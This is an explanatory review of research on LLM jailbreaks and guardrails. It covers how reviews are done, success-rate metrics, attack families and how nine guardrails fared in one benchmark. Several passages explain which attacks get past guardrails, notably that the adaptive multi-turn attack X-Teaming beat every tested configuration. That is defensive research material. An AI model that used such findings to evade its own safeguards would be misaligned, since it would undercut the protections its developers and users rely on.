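# Is there no universal guardrail for language models? What systematic reviews of jailbreaks and defences show

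## What would a universal guardrail be?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. A guardrail is a mechanism outside the model's own training that inspects prompts, internal states or outputs and can block them. Researchers have published dozens of jailbreak methods and dozens of guardrails since 2023, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups reviewed the field and tested many attacks against many defences. People often summarize the results by saying that there is no universal guardrail.

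The claim that there is no universal guardrail can mean quite different things. Some readings are close to trivial, and one, that no possible guardrail would stop every possible attack, is too strong for any experiment to establish.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a user prompting a system directly with the intention of getting round restrictions on its output. Experimenters count results instead, because intentions are hard to count. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of security paper that organises and evaluates existing work), describe a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and turns it into another prompt, $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The model $M$ answers with $R = M(P_j)$. A judge (a person or a program) then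 compares $R$ with the original request. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer does what that request asked for, so an attack that yields only useless text fails. The judge ignores the altered prompt because $T$ may have changed the wording so much that it no longer shows what the attacker wants.

### Where a guardrail sits

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) describes a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, output or both, and determines whether and how to act on the risk in them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025) adds the model's internal states to what a guardrail may inspect. In its notation, the guardrail returns either "allow" or "block", and after a "block" the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. An attack therefore succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model produces something harmful.

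An input guardrail checks only the prompt, before it reaches the model. A simple example is the perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a string is as ordinary text and blocks strings that look like gibberish. More elaborate guardrails use a second language model to infer the user's intent. Blocking a prompt at this stage saves computation because the main model never runs, but a prompt that looks innocent can still lead to a harmful answer.

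Guardrails that work during inference, while the model is computing its answer, use its hidden states or gradients (measures of how a small change in the input or the model would change the result). They need access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

A guardrail can be placed after the model, where it checks the answer, often together with the prompt. It can examine the content the attacker wants, but only after the model has written it. Position is one of six dimensions Wang and colleagues use to classify guardrails.

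Safety training works differently: it changes the model's parameters so that the model itself refuses. Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, a text that precedes whatever the user types, and rely on the model to follow them. Xu and colleagues sort defences by stage into five types: safety training, safety instructions, input filtering, intervention during inference and output filtering. They describe training as durable and say it adds little computation at run time, but each new model must be trained separately. A separate guardrail can, at least in principle, move from one model to the next, and a company that rents a model it cannot retrain may have few other options.

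The line between guardrails and models is not perfectly sharp. Xu and colleagues classify circuit breaking, a technique that interrupts a model when harmful internal states appear, as a form of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues classify it as a guardrail, even though they describe guardrails as external mechanisms. Dong and colleagues also remark that the division of responsibility between model and guardrail may not be clear-cut, and this affects any attempt to measure guardrails.

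### Four rates

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to a model with no guardrail, and 50 of them produce harmful output. The tester then puts a guardrail in front of the model and sends the same 100 attacks. The guardrail blocks 60. Of the 40 that get through, the model refuses 30 and answers 10 harmfully. The tester also sends 100 harmless requests, and the guardrail blocks 6 of them.

| Rate | What it counts | In the example |
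|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacks that end in harmful output from the whole system | 50% without the guardrail, 10% with it |
| Pass guardrail rate (PGR) | attacks that the guardrail lets through, whether or not the model then refuses | 40% |
| Defence success rate (DSR) | relative fall in ASR once the defence is in place | (50 − 10) / 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | harmless requests that the guardrail blocks | 6% |

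The PGR measures the guardrail alone, while the ASR measures the guardrail and the model together, so the two can differ widely. If a second guardrail also blocks 60 attacks, but the model would have refused 50 of those anyway, its PGR is also 40%. However, 40 harmful answers still reach the user, and the DSR drops to 20%.

Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against AutoDAN, an attack that optimises prompts while keeping them readable. The filter let every AutoDAN prompt through to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for a PGR of 100%. The ASR was 2%, but it was also 2% without any guardrail, so the protection came entirely from the model's own refusals. The filter also passed every prompt to Vicuna-13b, an older open model with weaker safety training, and the ASR was 66% with or without the filter.

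PGR can mislead when it is used to compare a guardrail's performance on prompts and on outputs. For a guardrail that reads outputs, Wang and colleagues count a pass only when it misses harmful content in the answer, so an attack that the model refuses does not count as a pass. The PGR of the output version therefore equals its ASR for the three guard models that they ran on both prompts and outputs. When WildGuard, one of the three, protected Llama-3, its ASR was similar on prompts (14%) and outputs (16%), but its average PGR was 35% on prompts and 16% on outputs, which wrongly suggests that it works far better on outputs.

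DSR measures the fall in attack success relative to the starting point, so a fall from 2% to 1% gives the same 50% as a fall from 80% to 40%. DSR is negative when an attack succeeds more often with the defence than without it. One attack succeeded in 91% of attempts against the bare Llama-3 and in 96% when the perplexity filter was added. That attack writes new prompts on each run, so a difference of a few points may well be due to chance.

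FPR depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 benign prompts that look toxic. The highest FPR of any guardrail was 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the toxic-looking prompts.

### The attacks

Wang and colleagues divide jailbreaks into five families.

- In manual attacks people write the prompts themselves, often playing the model's readiness to follow instructions or take on a role against its safety rules.
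- Optimisation-based attacks use a search program that alters a prompt step by step to make a compliant answer more likely.
- In generated attacks a second language model writes the prompts, and may revise them after each refusal.
- Disguised or multilingual attacks keep the meaning of a request but put it in a form, or a language, that the model's safety training barely covered.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages of a conversation, each of which looks fairly harmless by itself.

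Other taxonomies group the techniques differently. NIST uses three broad categories and Xu and colleagues use seven, so "works against every family" means something slightly different in each.

Attacks across the families can also be divided into static and adaptive. A static attack uses the same fixed set of prompts against every defence, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Three of the nine attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments were adaptive. One of them, X-Teaming, is also a multi-turn attack and produced the 91% and 96% figures above.

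### Universal over what?

Wang and colleagues find that existing guardrails generally lack "universality", meaning that many do not adapt readily to other models, attack types or settings. The term covers several properties, and a guardrail can have one without the others.

A universal guardrail usually means one that works against every family of attack. A perplexity filter isn't universal in this sense, because it catches gibberish but misses attacks written in fluent language.

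A guardrail might instead be universal across protected models. Gradient Cuff, which examines the protected model's gradients, left Llama-3 with an average ASR of 15% and Vicuna with 41%. One would expect such a difference from a method that relies on the model's own safety training. But the ASR also varies between models when the guardrail doesn't examine them. WildGuard, when it read only prompts, missed 79.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts in Bengali. This miss rate was the same for both models because the prompts were the same, yet the ASR was 4.4% with Llama-3 and 18.7% with Vicuna. The guardrail therefore transferred perfectly between the two models when measured by PGR, but not when measured by ASR.

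Universality across kinds of attack is a wider demand, because it covers more than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party, such as the developer. The untrusted text may be in a web page or document that the model reads for an innocent user. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines the term more loosely, to include any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. By that definition, a jailbreak is one kind of prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners put prompt injection first on OWASP's list of risks for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. A guardrail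 that stopped every jailbreak in the narrow sense but no injections would leave prompt injection at the top of that list.

Evaluation results can also go out of date. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment and that new attacks may change the assessment. Xu and colleagues explain that attackers have the easier job because they need to find only one way through, while the defender has to anticipate a broad and changing range of attacks. Xu and colleagues also point out that an attack that once worked well may fail on a newer version of the same model, so a guardrail's scores on an old set of attacks can improve even if the guardrail has not.

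Finally, a guardrail might be universal across goals, meaning that it is secure, light on computing resources and unobtrusive at the same time. Wang and colleagues rank their guardrails on ASR, PGR, delay, memory use and FPR, and conclude that "no single guardrail excels across all dimensions". This is a finding about trade-offs, though it is easily misread as one about attacks. It would still be true if one guardrail stopped every attack but took ten seconds to do it. In 2024, Dong and colleagues had already doubted that there would be "one method that rules them all", but they were considering a guardrail that must handle toxicity, privacy, fairness and false statements together, where the requirements can conflict.

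The word "universal" is also used for attacks, which causes confusion. NIST calls an *attack* universal if it works on a range of separate queries, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. Similarly, a universal jailbreak is one attack method that works on most forbidden requests to a given system. A guardrail can fail to be universal even if no universal jailbreak exists for it. For example, an attack that succeeds on 5% of forbidden requests falls far short of a universal jailbreak, but it disproves a claim that the guardrail keeps every attack's success rate below 1%.

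### A definition with numbers in it

To say that a guardrail is or is not universal, one has to fix a protected model, a class of attacks $A$ and a set of harmless requests. Write $\text{ASR}(a, G)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ when guardrail $G$ protects the model. Then $G$ is universal over $A$ at levels $e$ and $d$ if

$$\max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a, G) \le e \quad \text{and} \quad \text{FPR}(G) \le d.$$

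If $e$ is 5% and $d$ is 2%, for example, each attack in the class may succeed at most one time in twenty, and the guardrail may block at most one harmless request in fifty.

The second condition is needed because a guardrail can easily meet the first by blocking everything. Its ASR and PGR would be zero and its DSR 100%, but its FPR would also be 100% and nobody could use the system. Xu and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a defence that always returns safe-looking but uninformative answers can score as robust on the common metrics. Such a defence technically blocks nothing, so its FPR would not reveal the problem. They therefore also measure how much worse the defended model becomes at ordinary tasks.

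The first condition depends on a guardrail's highest attack success rate (ASR) across attacks, whereas most leaderboards report the average. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, had the best average ASR in Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 when it read prompts: 13.5% over nine attacks. Its ASR was 92% against X-Teaming and averaged under 4% on the other eight. The average is the right figure if attempts arrive in the same mix as in the test, but an attacker who can choose the attack will use X-Teaming, where the ASR is 92%.

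Adding easily blocked attacks to a test lowers the average, but the maximum can only stay the same or rise. A test on a finite list of attacks can therefore show that a guardrail is not universal over a larger class of attacks, but not that it is.

A guardrail can meet this definition for a limited class of attacks. With Llama-3 as the model, WildGuard, applied to the model's outputs, kept the success rate of each of the seven single-message attacks in Wang and colleagues' set at 9% or less, and its FPR on the suspicious-looking harmless prompts stayed below 5%. It is therefore a universal guardrail over that class at $e$ = 10% and $d$ = 5%. If Vicuna replaces Llama-3, one of the seven attacks succeeds 41% of the time. If the model is still Llama-3 but the class also includes the two multi-turn attacks, the maximum success rate rises to 95%.

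Some of the protection can come from the model itself. Without a guardrail, Llama-3 held six of the nine attacks to success rates of 13% or less. An empty guardrail, which blocks nothing and so has an FPR of zero, is therefore universal over those six at $e$ = 15%. A claim of universality can be tested only if it specifies the protected model, the attacks and the two levels. The mathematical impossibility proofs apply to the broadest case, in which $A$ contains every possible prompt.

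### Two claims that sound alike

"Every guardrail is beaten by some attack" and "some attack beats every guardrail" differ only in the order of the words, and people slide from one to the other. Counting a guardrail as beaten when an attack's ASR exceeds $e$, the claims are:

$$\forall G \; \exists a: \text{ASR}(a, G) > e \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists a \; \forall G: \text{ASR}(a, G) > e.$$

The left-hand claim allows each guardrail to have its own weak spot, while the right-hand claim requires a single attack that works against all of them. The right-hand claim implies the left-hand one, but not the reverse.

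Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama-3 can serve for both. They ran nine guardrails in 13 configurations, and X-Teaming succeeded at least 64% of the time against every one. For those 13, and any $e$ below 64%, the stronger claim is true. Now leave out the multi-turn attacks and set $e$ at 4%. Each of the 13 configurations still loses to at least one of the remaining seven attacks, but none of the seven beats all 13. The weaker claim holds and the stronger one fails. Raise $e$ to 10% and even the weaker claim fails, because five configurations hold all seven attacks below that level. (Several of these rates rest on 100 prompts, so 3% and 5% are two prompts apart. The example shows how the logic works and should not decide which guardrail to buy.)

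Combining several guardrails looks promising if each has a different weak spot, but less so if one attack gets past all of them. Even then, two guardrails might catch different attempts at the same attack.

The distinction is clear for fixed prompts but less so for adaptive attacks. X-Teaming is a method that wrote different prompts for different guardrails, so the 64% figure does not mean that one fixed text gets past all 13 configurations. But if every guardrail can be beaten by some prompt, then a search method that finds such a prompt each time is a single attack that beats every guardrail. For adaptive methods, how much the two claims differ therefore depends on how hard it is to find those prompts.

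## How are reviews of jailbreaks and defences carried out?

To show that no guardrail is universal, a review needs good tests and a reasonably complete list of guardrails, since any guardrail it leaves out might be the exception. Missing an attack is less serious for this claim, because it can only make guardrails look more universal than they are. Reviewers compile their lists of guardrails in very different ways.

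### Three kinds of review

In a narrative survey, experts describe and organise the work they consider important, but they do not have to explain how they found it. Such a survey can explain how guardrails work and show that a type of attack exists, which takes only one example. It gives weak support to statements about "most guardrails" or "no guardrail", because readers cannot tell what the experts missed.

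In a systematic review, the reviewers state their question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for keeping a study, and they report how many studies they excluded at each step. Another team can then repeat the search and look for gaps. But the reviewers still depend on other people's experiments. If every guardrail paper they collected used an easy set of attacks, even a flawless search would not make up for the weak tests.

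The SoK comes from computer security. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of that field's main conferences, has invited such papers since 2010. According to its calls for papers, an SoK should offer a new viewpoint on an established area, strong evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a convincing taxonomy. Referees judge a submission by its treatment of existing work, so it needs neither experiments nor a documented search. An SoK with experiments has a great advantage over the other kinds of review because its authors can test several guardrails against the same attacks, on the same model and with the same judge. The results apply directly only to the guardrails tested.

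The SoK by Xu and colleagues, accepted at the 2026 symposium, includes the programme committee's reasons for accepting it. The committee praised its systematic account of attacks and defences, its new evaluation framework and the breadth of its tests. None of the reasons concerns how Xu and colleagues found the literature they reviewed.

These labels overlap in practice. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) call *LLM in the Middle* a systematic review in the subtitle, a survey in the abstract and a systematisation of knowledge in the methods section. A review's methods are therefore a safer guide to its type than its label.

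### Rules from medicine and software engineering

Most of the rules for systematic reviews come from medicine, where doctors need to know what all the trials of a treatment show together. In 2009 a group of medical researchers published PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), which the PRISMA 2020 statement revised. It consists of a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram that shows how many studies the reviewers found, dropped and kept. Because PRISMA covers only reporting, a team can follow it fully and still run a poor search.

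Barbara Kitchenham of Keele University adapted medical guidelines for systematic reviews to software engineering in 2004 and expanded them with Stuart Charters in 2007. Later guidelines cover "multivocal" reviews, which also include grey literature, such as technical reports, web pages and other material published outside the usual academic channels. On a broad definition, grey literature includes preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

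Whether a review includes grey literature greatly affects which guardrails it covers. Wang and colleagues' table of existing guardrails lists 27 of its 45 entries as preprints and one, Meta's Prompt Guard, as a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A reviewer who accepted only entries with a peer-reviewed venue would have excluded more than half the list, including Llama Guard (Meta's guard model) and GuardReasoner.

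### One systematic review, step by step

Moia and colleagues followed PRISMA. Their subject is wider than jailbreaks. They wanted to identify the main security and privacy threats to systems built on language models, the available countermeasures, and how a system's design changes its risks. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv. Their query combined six terms for the technology, such as "LLM" and "chatbot", with 16 terms for security, such as "attack", "jailbreak" and "privacy".

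| Step | Change | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Search of four databases | | 2,217 |
| Remove duplicates | −214 | 2,003 |
| Screen titles | −1,487 | 516 |
| Screen abstracts | −80 | 436 |
| Read in full: too little substance | −106 | 330 |
| Read in full: only marginally relevant | −93 | 237 |
| Set earlier reviews apart | −81 | 156 |
| Add studies from reference lists | +42 | 198 |

The reviewers had to report these numbers, so readers can check that they add up, and they do. The selection also depended on judgement. The reviewers discarded almost three quarters of the 2,003 papers on the title alone. They then read 436 in full and dropped 199 of them by what they call a subjective analysis. Another team could therefore repeat the search exactly and still end up with a different set of papers.

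The 42 late additions make up 21% of the final set, so the database search missed at least that share of the studies the reviewers wanted. The query's wording may partly explain this, since it contains neither "guardrail" nor "safety" and could find a guardrail paper only if the paper also used a word such as "attack" or "risk". Most such papers probably do, but this is why reviewers should publish their search terms. Following up references helps to fill the gaps, though it favours older and better-known work because new papers appear in few reference lists.

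The 81 earlier reviews make up about a third of the 237 papers kept after the full reading, or roughly one review for every two studies that proposed an attack or a defence. Moia and colleagues compare 23 earlier surveys in a table and criticise much of this literature for covering one class of attack at a time. They add that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, so a count of papers on jailbreaks depends on how the reviewer defines the term.

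Moia and colleagues built a classification from the 198 studies. They rated the severity of each threat and matched defences to the threats they reduce and to the stages of development at which a company can apply them. The classification is useful for someone planning a product, but it cannot settle whether a guardrail is universal, because it shows which threats a defence addresses without a common test of how well the defence works.

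### A narrower search

In *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed only multi-turn attacks. They call their paper an SoK (systematization of knowledge), but they followed the principles of systematic reviews and the guidance for multivocal ones. They first read some representative papers to learn which words researchers use for these attacks. Then they searched six academic libraries and preprint sites, looked at official project pages, and traced citations backwards and forwards. They completed the last update on August 10, 2026.

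The inclusion rules define multi-turn attacks strictly. An attack must involve at least two queries with the model's replies, or coordinate several conversations towards one jailbreak. A single prompt that contains an invented conversation does not qualify. Without such a rule, two reviewers could report very different numbers of multi-turn attacks from the same papers.

Li and colleagues' search produced 60 distinct records, of which they dropped four. The remaining 56 comprise 45 attack methods and 11 earlier surveys, benchmarks and SoKs, including the SoKs by Wang and Xu. Four rejections out of 60 is strikingly few for a search that used terms as common as "iterative" and "adaptive", which would normally bring in many irrelevant papers, so most of the sifting probably happened before the count began. By contrast, the PRISMA-style account by Moia and colleagues includes this earlier stage.

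Li and colleagues were more careful in another respect. A second reviewer checked the retained records and the first reviewer's classifications. The two agreed on 40 of the 45 attack methods and settled the other five by going back to the original papers. Most of the disagreements were about whether an attack revises its strategy during the conversation or only prepares it beforehand, and whether parallel conversations are coordinated. This kind of check catches misclassified studies but helps much less with finding studies that never entered the collection.

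Li and colleagues deliberately included preprints and project pages because the field moves too fast for journals and conferences to keep up. As a result, some of the 45 methods rest on claims that no referee has examined. Their list also cannot show which guardrails exist, because they set out to collect attacks.

### How the benchmarkers chose their defences

Neither of the two SoKs that tested defences states a search procedure. Wang and colleagues call their table of 45 guardrails comprehensive but name no databases, search terms or rules for inclusion. Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks and 20 defences without explaining how they found them. Both lists may be good, but readers cannot check this.

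| Review | Stated search | Collection | Choice of defences to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moia and colleagues | yes | 198 studies, 81 earlier reviews | none tested |
| Li and colleagues | yes | 45 attacks, 11 earlier reviews and benchmarks | experiments on attacks only |
| Wang and colleagues | no | 45 guardrails | 9, described as "popular" |
| Xu and colleagues | no | 34 attacks, 20 defences | 5, meant to cover all categories |

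Wang and colleagues picked at least one attack from each of their five families. They explain their choice of nine guardrails only by calling them popular, and do not say how they measured popularity. The nine cover a fair range, including guardrails at all three positions and methods from simple rules to GuardReasoner. But both of the guardrails that work during inference examine gradients, although the table contains at least six that monitor hidden states. The nine also exclude Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail in the table from the AI company Anthropic, whose developers had people attack it for thousands of hours. Extending a conclusion from the nine to the other 36 requires assuming that popular guardrails are typical, and they may not be.

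Xu and colleagues had a clearer principle. They wanted to test every category of defence in their taxonomy, but they tested none that intervene during inference, even though the list has four of these, three with public code. Of the five defences they tested, two filter inputs, one adds safety instructions, one retrains the model and one rewrites outputs. Only the two input filters, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard, are clearly guardrails, so findings about the five defences are mostly not about guardrails.

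Xu and colleagues also chose their attacks unevenly. They say they took one or two from each of seven categories, but four of the 13 are in the category they call strategy-based, which covers attacks that use framing or persuasion tricks devised by people. An average over the 13 attacks gives that category four times the weight of the multi-turn category, which has only one attack.

Xu and colleagues list public code for all 13 attacks and all five defences. Li and colleagues likewise tested only the types of attack for which they could get working implementations, and analysed the other types on paper. This is understandable, since rebuilding a system from a written description is slow and the result may not match the original. But it means reviewers can say least about private systems, which may include some of the strongest.

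### The obstacle to pooling

In medicine, a systematic review often leads to a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of many studies into one estimate. In the simplest version, each study $i$ reports an estimate $\theta_i$ with a standard error $\text{SE}_i$, and the pooled estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}.$$

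More precise studies get more weight. The method assumes that the studies measure the same thing.

None of the four reviews pools results in this way, and the earlier works they compare suggest that few others do. Xu and colleagues compare 28 works on jailbreaks: 14 benchmarks, seven surveys, six frameworks and one threat model. Li and colleagues compare 11: seven surveys, three systematisation of knowledge papers (SoKs) and one benchmark. Neither list includes anything classed as a meta-analysis. Taxonomies are easier to produce because a reviewer can sort methods from their descriptions without reconciling any numbers.

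Xu and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 works assess attacks by ASR alone, but ASR does not mean the same thing in every study, so pooled results can mislead. For example, MultiJail is an attack that puts harmful requests into other languages. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a guardrail, it succeeded 4.4% of the time in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 47% of the time in those by Xu and colleagues. The tests used 315 and 200 prompts respectively, so chance cannot explain the gap. The formula above gives a pooled ASR of about 8.5%, and simply adding up successes and attempts gives 21%, but neither figure matches what either group observed.

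Different **prompts** are one reason for such gaps. Wang and colleagues used ready-made MultiJail prompts in Bengali, while Xu and colleagues started from the 200 harmful goals in HarmBench, a public test set. When Xu and colleagues switched to a new set of goals, MultiJail's success rate against the same model fell from 47% to 30%.

The reviews also judged answers differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each answer from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success. Xu and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o with a scale from 1 to 10, added Llama Guard as a second judge, and asked people to settle disagreements. They found that the choice of judge alone could shift the measured ASR by almost 12 percentage points from the human verdict.

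Then there is the attacker's budget. Li and colleagues define success for a multi-turn attack as

$$\exists\, t \le N: \; s_t \ge \tau,$$

where $s_t$ is the judge's score after turn $t$, $N$ is the maximum number of turns and $\tau$ is the score that counts as harmful. For a given attack, a larger $N$ can only raise the success rate and a higher $\tau$ can only lower it, so an ASR without both numbers is hard to interpret. The effect can be large. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but the direction is the same.

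ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 22.7% of the time against the undefended Llama-3 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used 600 fixed queries. It succeeded 68% of the time when Xu and colleagues let it respond to the model for up to 20 turns. Xu and colleagues use its developers' later name for it, ActorBreaker, so a meta-analyst could miss that both results are for the same attack. Li and colleagues checked for such aliases when they removed duplicates. Token use also varies between attacks, from about 900 tokens (pieces of text) per goal to about 444,000 in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

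Pooling the effect of a guardrail, rather than the raw success rates, could partly cancel out differences between studies. Medical researchers compare treated with untreated patients partly to cancel out differences between hospitals. The DSR is a similar relative measure. But Llama Guard is the only defence that both SoKs tested, and their results for it differ even on this measure. As an input filter for Llama-3 against MultiJail, it had a DSR of 0% in one SoK and 72% in the other. The two groups may have used different versions of Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters, while Xu and colleagues imply that theirs was larger.

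More elaborate statistics can allow for real differences between studies. A random-effects model, for instance, treats each study's true result as a draw from a wider distribution and estimates that distribution's average. Here the average would cover whatever models, prompts, judges and budgets researchers happened to choose, a mixture that no attacker or company faces. The calculation would also require a measure of how much results vary when someone repeats the same attack, and according to Xu and colleagues, none of the 28 earlier works measured this.

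A review that runs new experiments avoids much of the problem, because one team can keep the model, the harmful goals and the judge the same while it changes the guardrail. A ranking of guardrails within one SoK therefore deserves more trust than a comparison of percentages from two different SoKs.

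## What did a direct comparison of nine guardrails find?

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails against the same nine attack methods, on the same two models and with the same judge. The best guardrail cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3 from 23.7% to 13.5%, and one attack got past every guardrail most of the time. These figures come from the paper's first version, dated June 2025. The version published in the symposium's proceedings in May 2026 also has a six-part taxonomy and the same evaluation framework, but individual numbers may differ.

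### Six ways to classify a guardrail

The taxonomy describes each guardrail along six dimensions.

- Position: whether the guardrail acts before, during or after the protected model's computation.
- Technique: whether it applies a rule, a small trained classifier or a full language model.
- Granularity: whether it judges single tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or a whole conversation.
- Reactivity: whether its criteria stay fixed or adjust while it is in use.
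- Applicability: whether it needs the protected model's internals or only the text going in and out.
- Explainability: whether it gives a reason for its verdict.

Some of these are related. For example, a guardrail that compares one number with a threshold can seldom show a user what was wrong with the request.

The results depend most on granularity, or how much of the conversation a guardrail checks at once. A guardrail that checks each message separately cannot detect a harmful request split across five innocent-looking messages. One that checks the whole conversation has the information it needs to detect the request, but may still misclassify it.

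### How the nine guardrails decide

The perplexity filter is the simplest of the nine. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a language model computes

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

and the filter blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low and random characters score very high.

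SmoothLLM also relies on the oddness of machine-made prompts. The idea is that a string found by a search program stops working after a few random changes. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the protected model on all of them. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal; otherwise the user gets one of the compliant answers. A jailbreak in plain language can still work despite many typing errors.

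Two guardrails use gradients. GradSafe pairs the user's prompt with a compliant opening, such as "Sure", and computes the gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions for certain parameters, so GradSafe blocks a prompt if its gradients are too similar to those of a few known harmful prompts.

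Gradient Cuff samples $N$ answers from the protected model and computes a "refusal loss",

$$\phi(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is a refusal and 0 otherwise. It blocks the prompt if the model mostly refuses. If not, it estimates how steeply $\phi$ changes when the prompt changes slightly, and blocks the prompt if the slope is large, because the model's willingness to answer tends to be less stable for harmful prompts.

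The other five guardrails use a second model trained for the job. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that Meta trained on examples of attacks, and it mostly recognises the form of an attack. Llama Guard is a much larger language model that receives a list of forbidden categories along with the text and returns "safe" or "unsafe". WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

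GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. To develop it, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 127,000 samples with 460,000 reasoning steps. They first trained the guard model to imitate this reasoning, then trained it further on hard samples to prefer reasoning that led to the right verdict. They report better performance and generalisation on 13 benchmarks covering three guardrail tasks.

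SelfDefend runs a "shadow" language model alongside the protected one. In one version the shadow model looks directly for a harmful part of the prompt, and in the other it first works out what the user intends. Wang and several of his co-authors developed SelfDefend, but it does not rank first in their comparison on either average ASR with Llama-3 or their composite score.

The comparison tested the nine guardrails in 13 configurations. Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each ran once on prompts ("Pre") and once on outputs ("Post"), SelfDefend ran in its two versions, and the other five ran in one version each. Testing every configuration against nine attacks gives 117 success rates for each protected model.

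### One attack hides behind the average

GuardReasoner (Pre) had the lowest average ASR on Llama-3, but its 13.5% includes the 92% for X-Teaming, the adaptive multi-turn attack. The average for the other eight attacks is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.135 - 0.92}{8} \approx 0.037.$$

The same calculation for the unprotected model gives 15.3%.

| Llama-3 | All nine attacks | X-Teaming | Other eight attacks |
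|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without a guardrail | 23.7% | 91% | 15.3% |
| ASR with GuardReasoner (Pre) | 13.5% | 92% | 3.7% |
| Relative fall (DSR) | 43% | −1% | 76% |

GuardReasoner removed about three quarters of the successes of eight attacks, but none of X-Teaming's, which make up 76% of the successes that remain in its average. Its defence success rate (DSR) of 43% therefore does not describe its performance against either the eight attacks or X-Teaming.

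The other configurations did little better against X-Teaming. Most left its success rate above 90%, and the lowest rate was 64%. The configuration with the 64% rate did best against the hardest attack, but it must have done worse than GuardReasoner against the other eight. No configuration had an average attack success rate below 13.5% across all nine attacks, so this one must have averaged at least 7% across the other eight, about twice GuardReasoner's rate.

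X-Teaming adapts its messages over a long conversation, and the comparison suggests that neither length nor adaptation alone is enough to explain its success. ActorAttack also spreads a request over several messages, but its queries are fixed, and it rarely succeeded even against the unprotected Llama-3. The other two adaptive attacks use single messages, and five configurations kept the success rate of every single-message attack below 10%.

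X-Teaming does both, planning a conversation and changing its approach in response to the system's replies. It may also have been allowed more attempts than the other attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success comes from the combination. But a guardrail that judges messages one at a time is poorly suited to stopping an attacker who can learn what it allows in each message.

With SmoothLLM, the average ASR on Llama-3 was 30.3%, higher than the 23.7% without any guardrail. Run-to-run variation in X-Teaming can explain only a small part of this increase. The average rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 59 points summed over the nine attacks. X-Teaming already succeeded 91% of the time, so it could add at most nine of those points. The other 50 must come from the remaining eight attacks, at an average of about six points each.

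There are two plausible reasons. The random changes may garble words that Llama-3 would otherwise have recognised as a sign of a harmful request. SmoothLLM also draws several answers per prompt and, when most of them comply, passes one of the compliant ones to the user. Either way, adding this guardrail to a model that already refuses most attacks can make it less safe, because the guardrail changes the input that the model's safety training has to handle. A guardrail that only returned "allow" or "block" could not make the model less safe on a fixed set of prompts, apart from chance variation in the model's answers.

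### A weaker model changes the picture

Vicuna refuses much less than Llama-3, so an attack that a guardrail misses is much more likely to end in harmful output on Vicuna. Without a guardrail, the nine attacks succeeded against Vicuna 62.3% of the time on average. (The paper gives 64.9%, but that doesn't match the nine figures in the same row.)

The guardrails' ranking changes with the model for the same reason. On Llama-3, the ranking by ASR depends on which guardrails happen to catch the few attacks that the model fails to refuse. On Vicuna, it depends on far more attacks, including many that Llama-3 would have refused.

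For example, WildGuard (Pre) missed most of the jailbreak prompts in Bengali. On Llama-3, these prompts succeeded equally often with and without the guardrail, and the gap in its coverage was visible only in the results for Vicuna.

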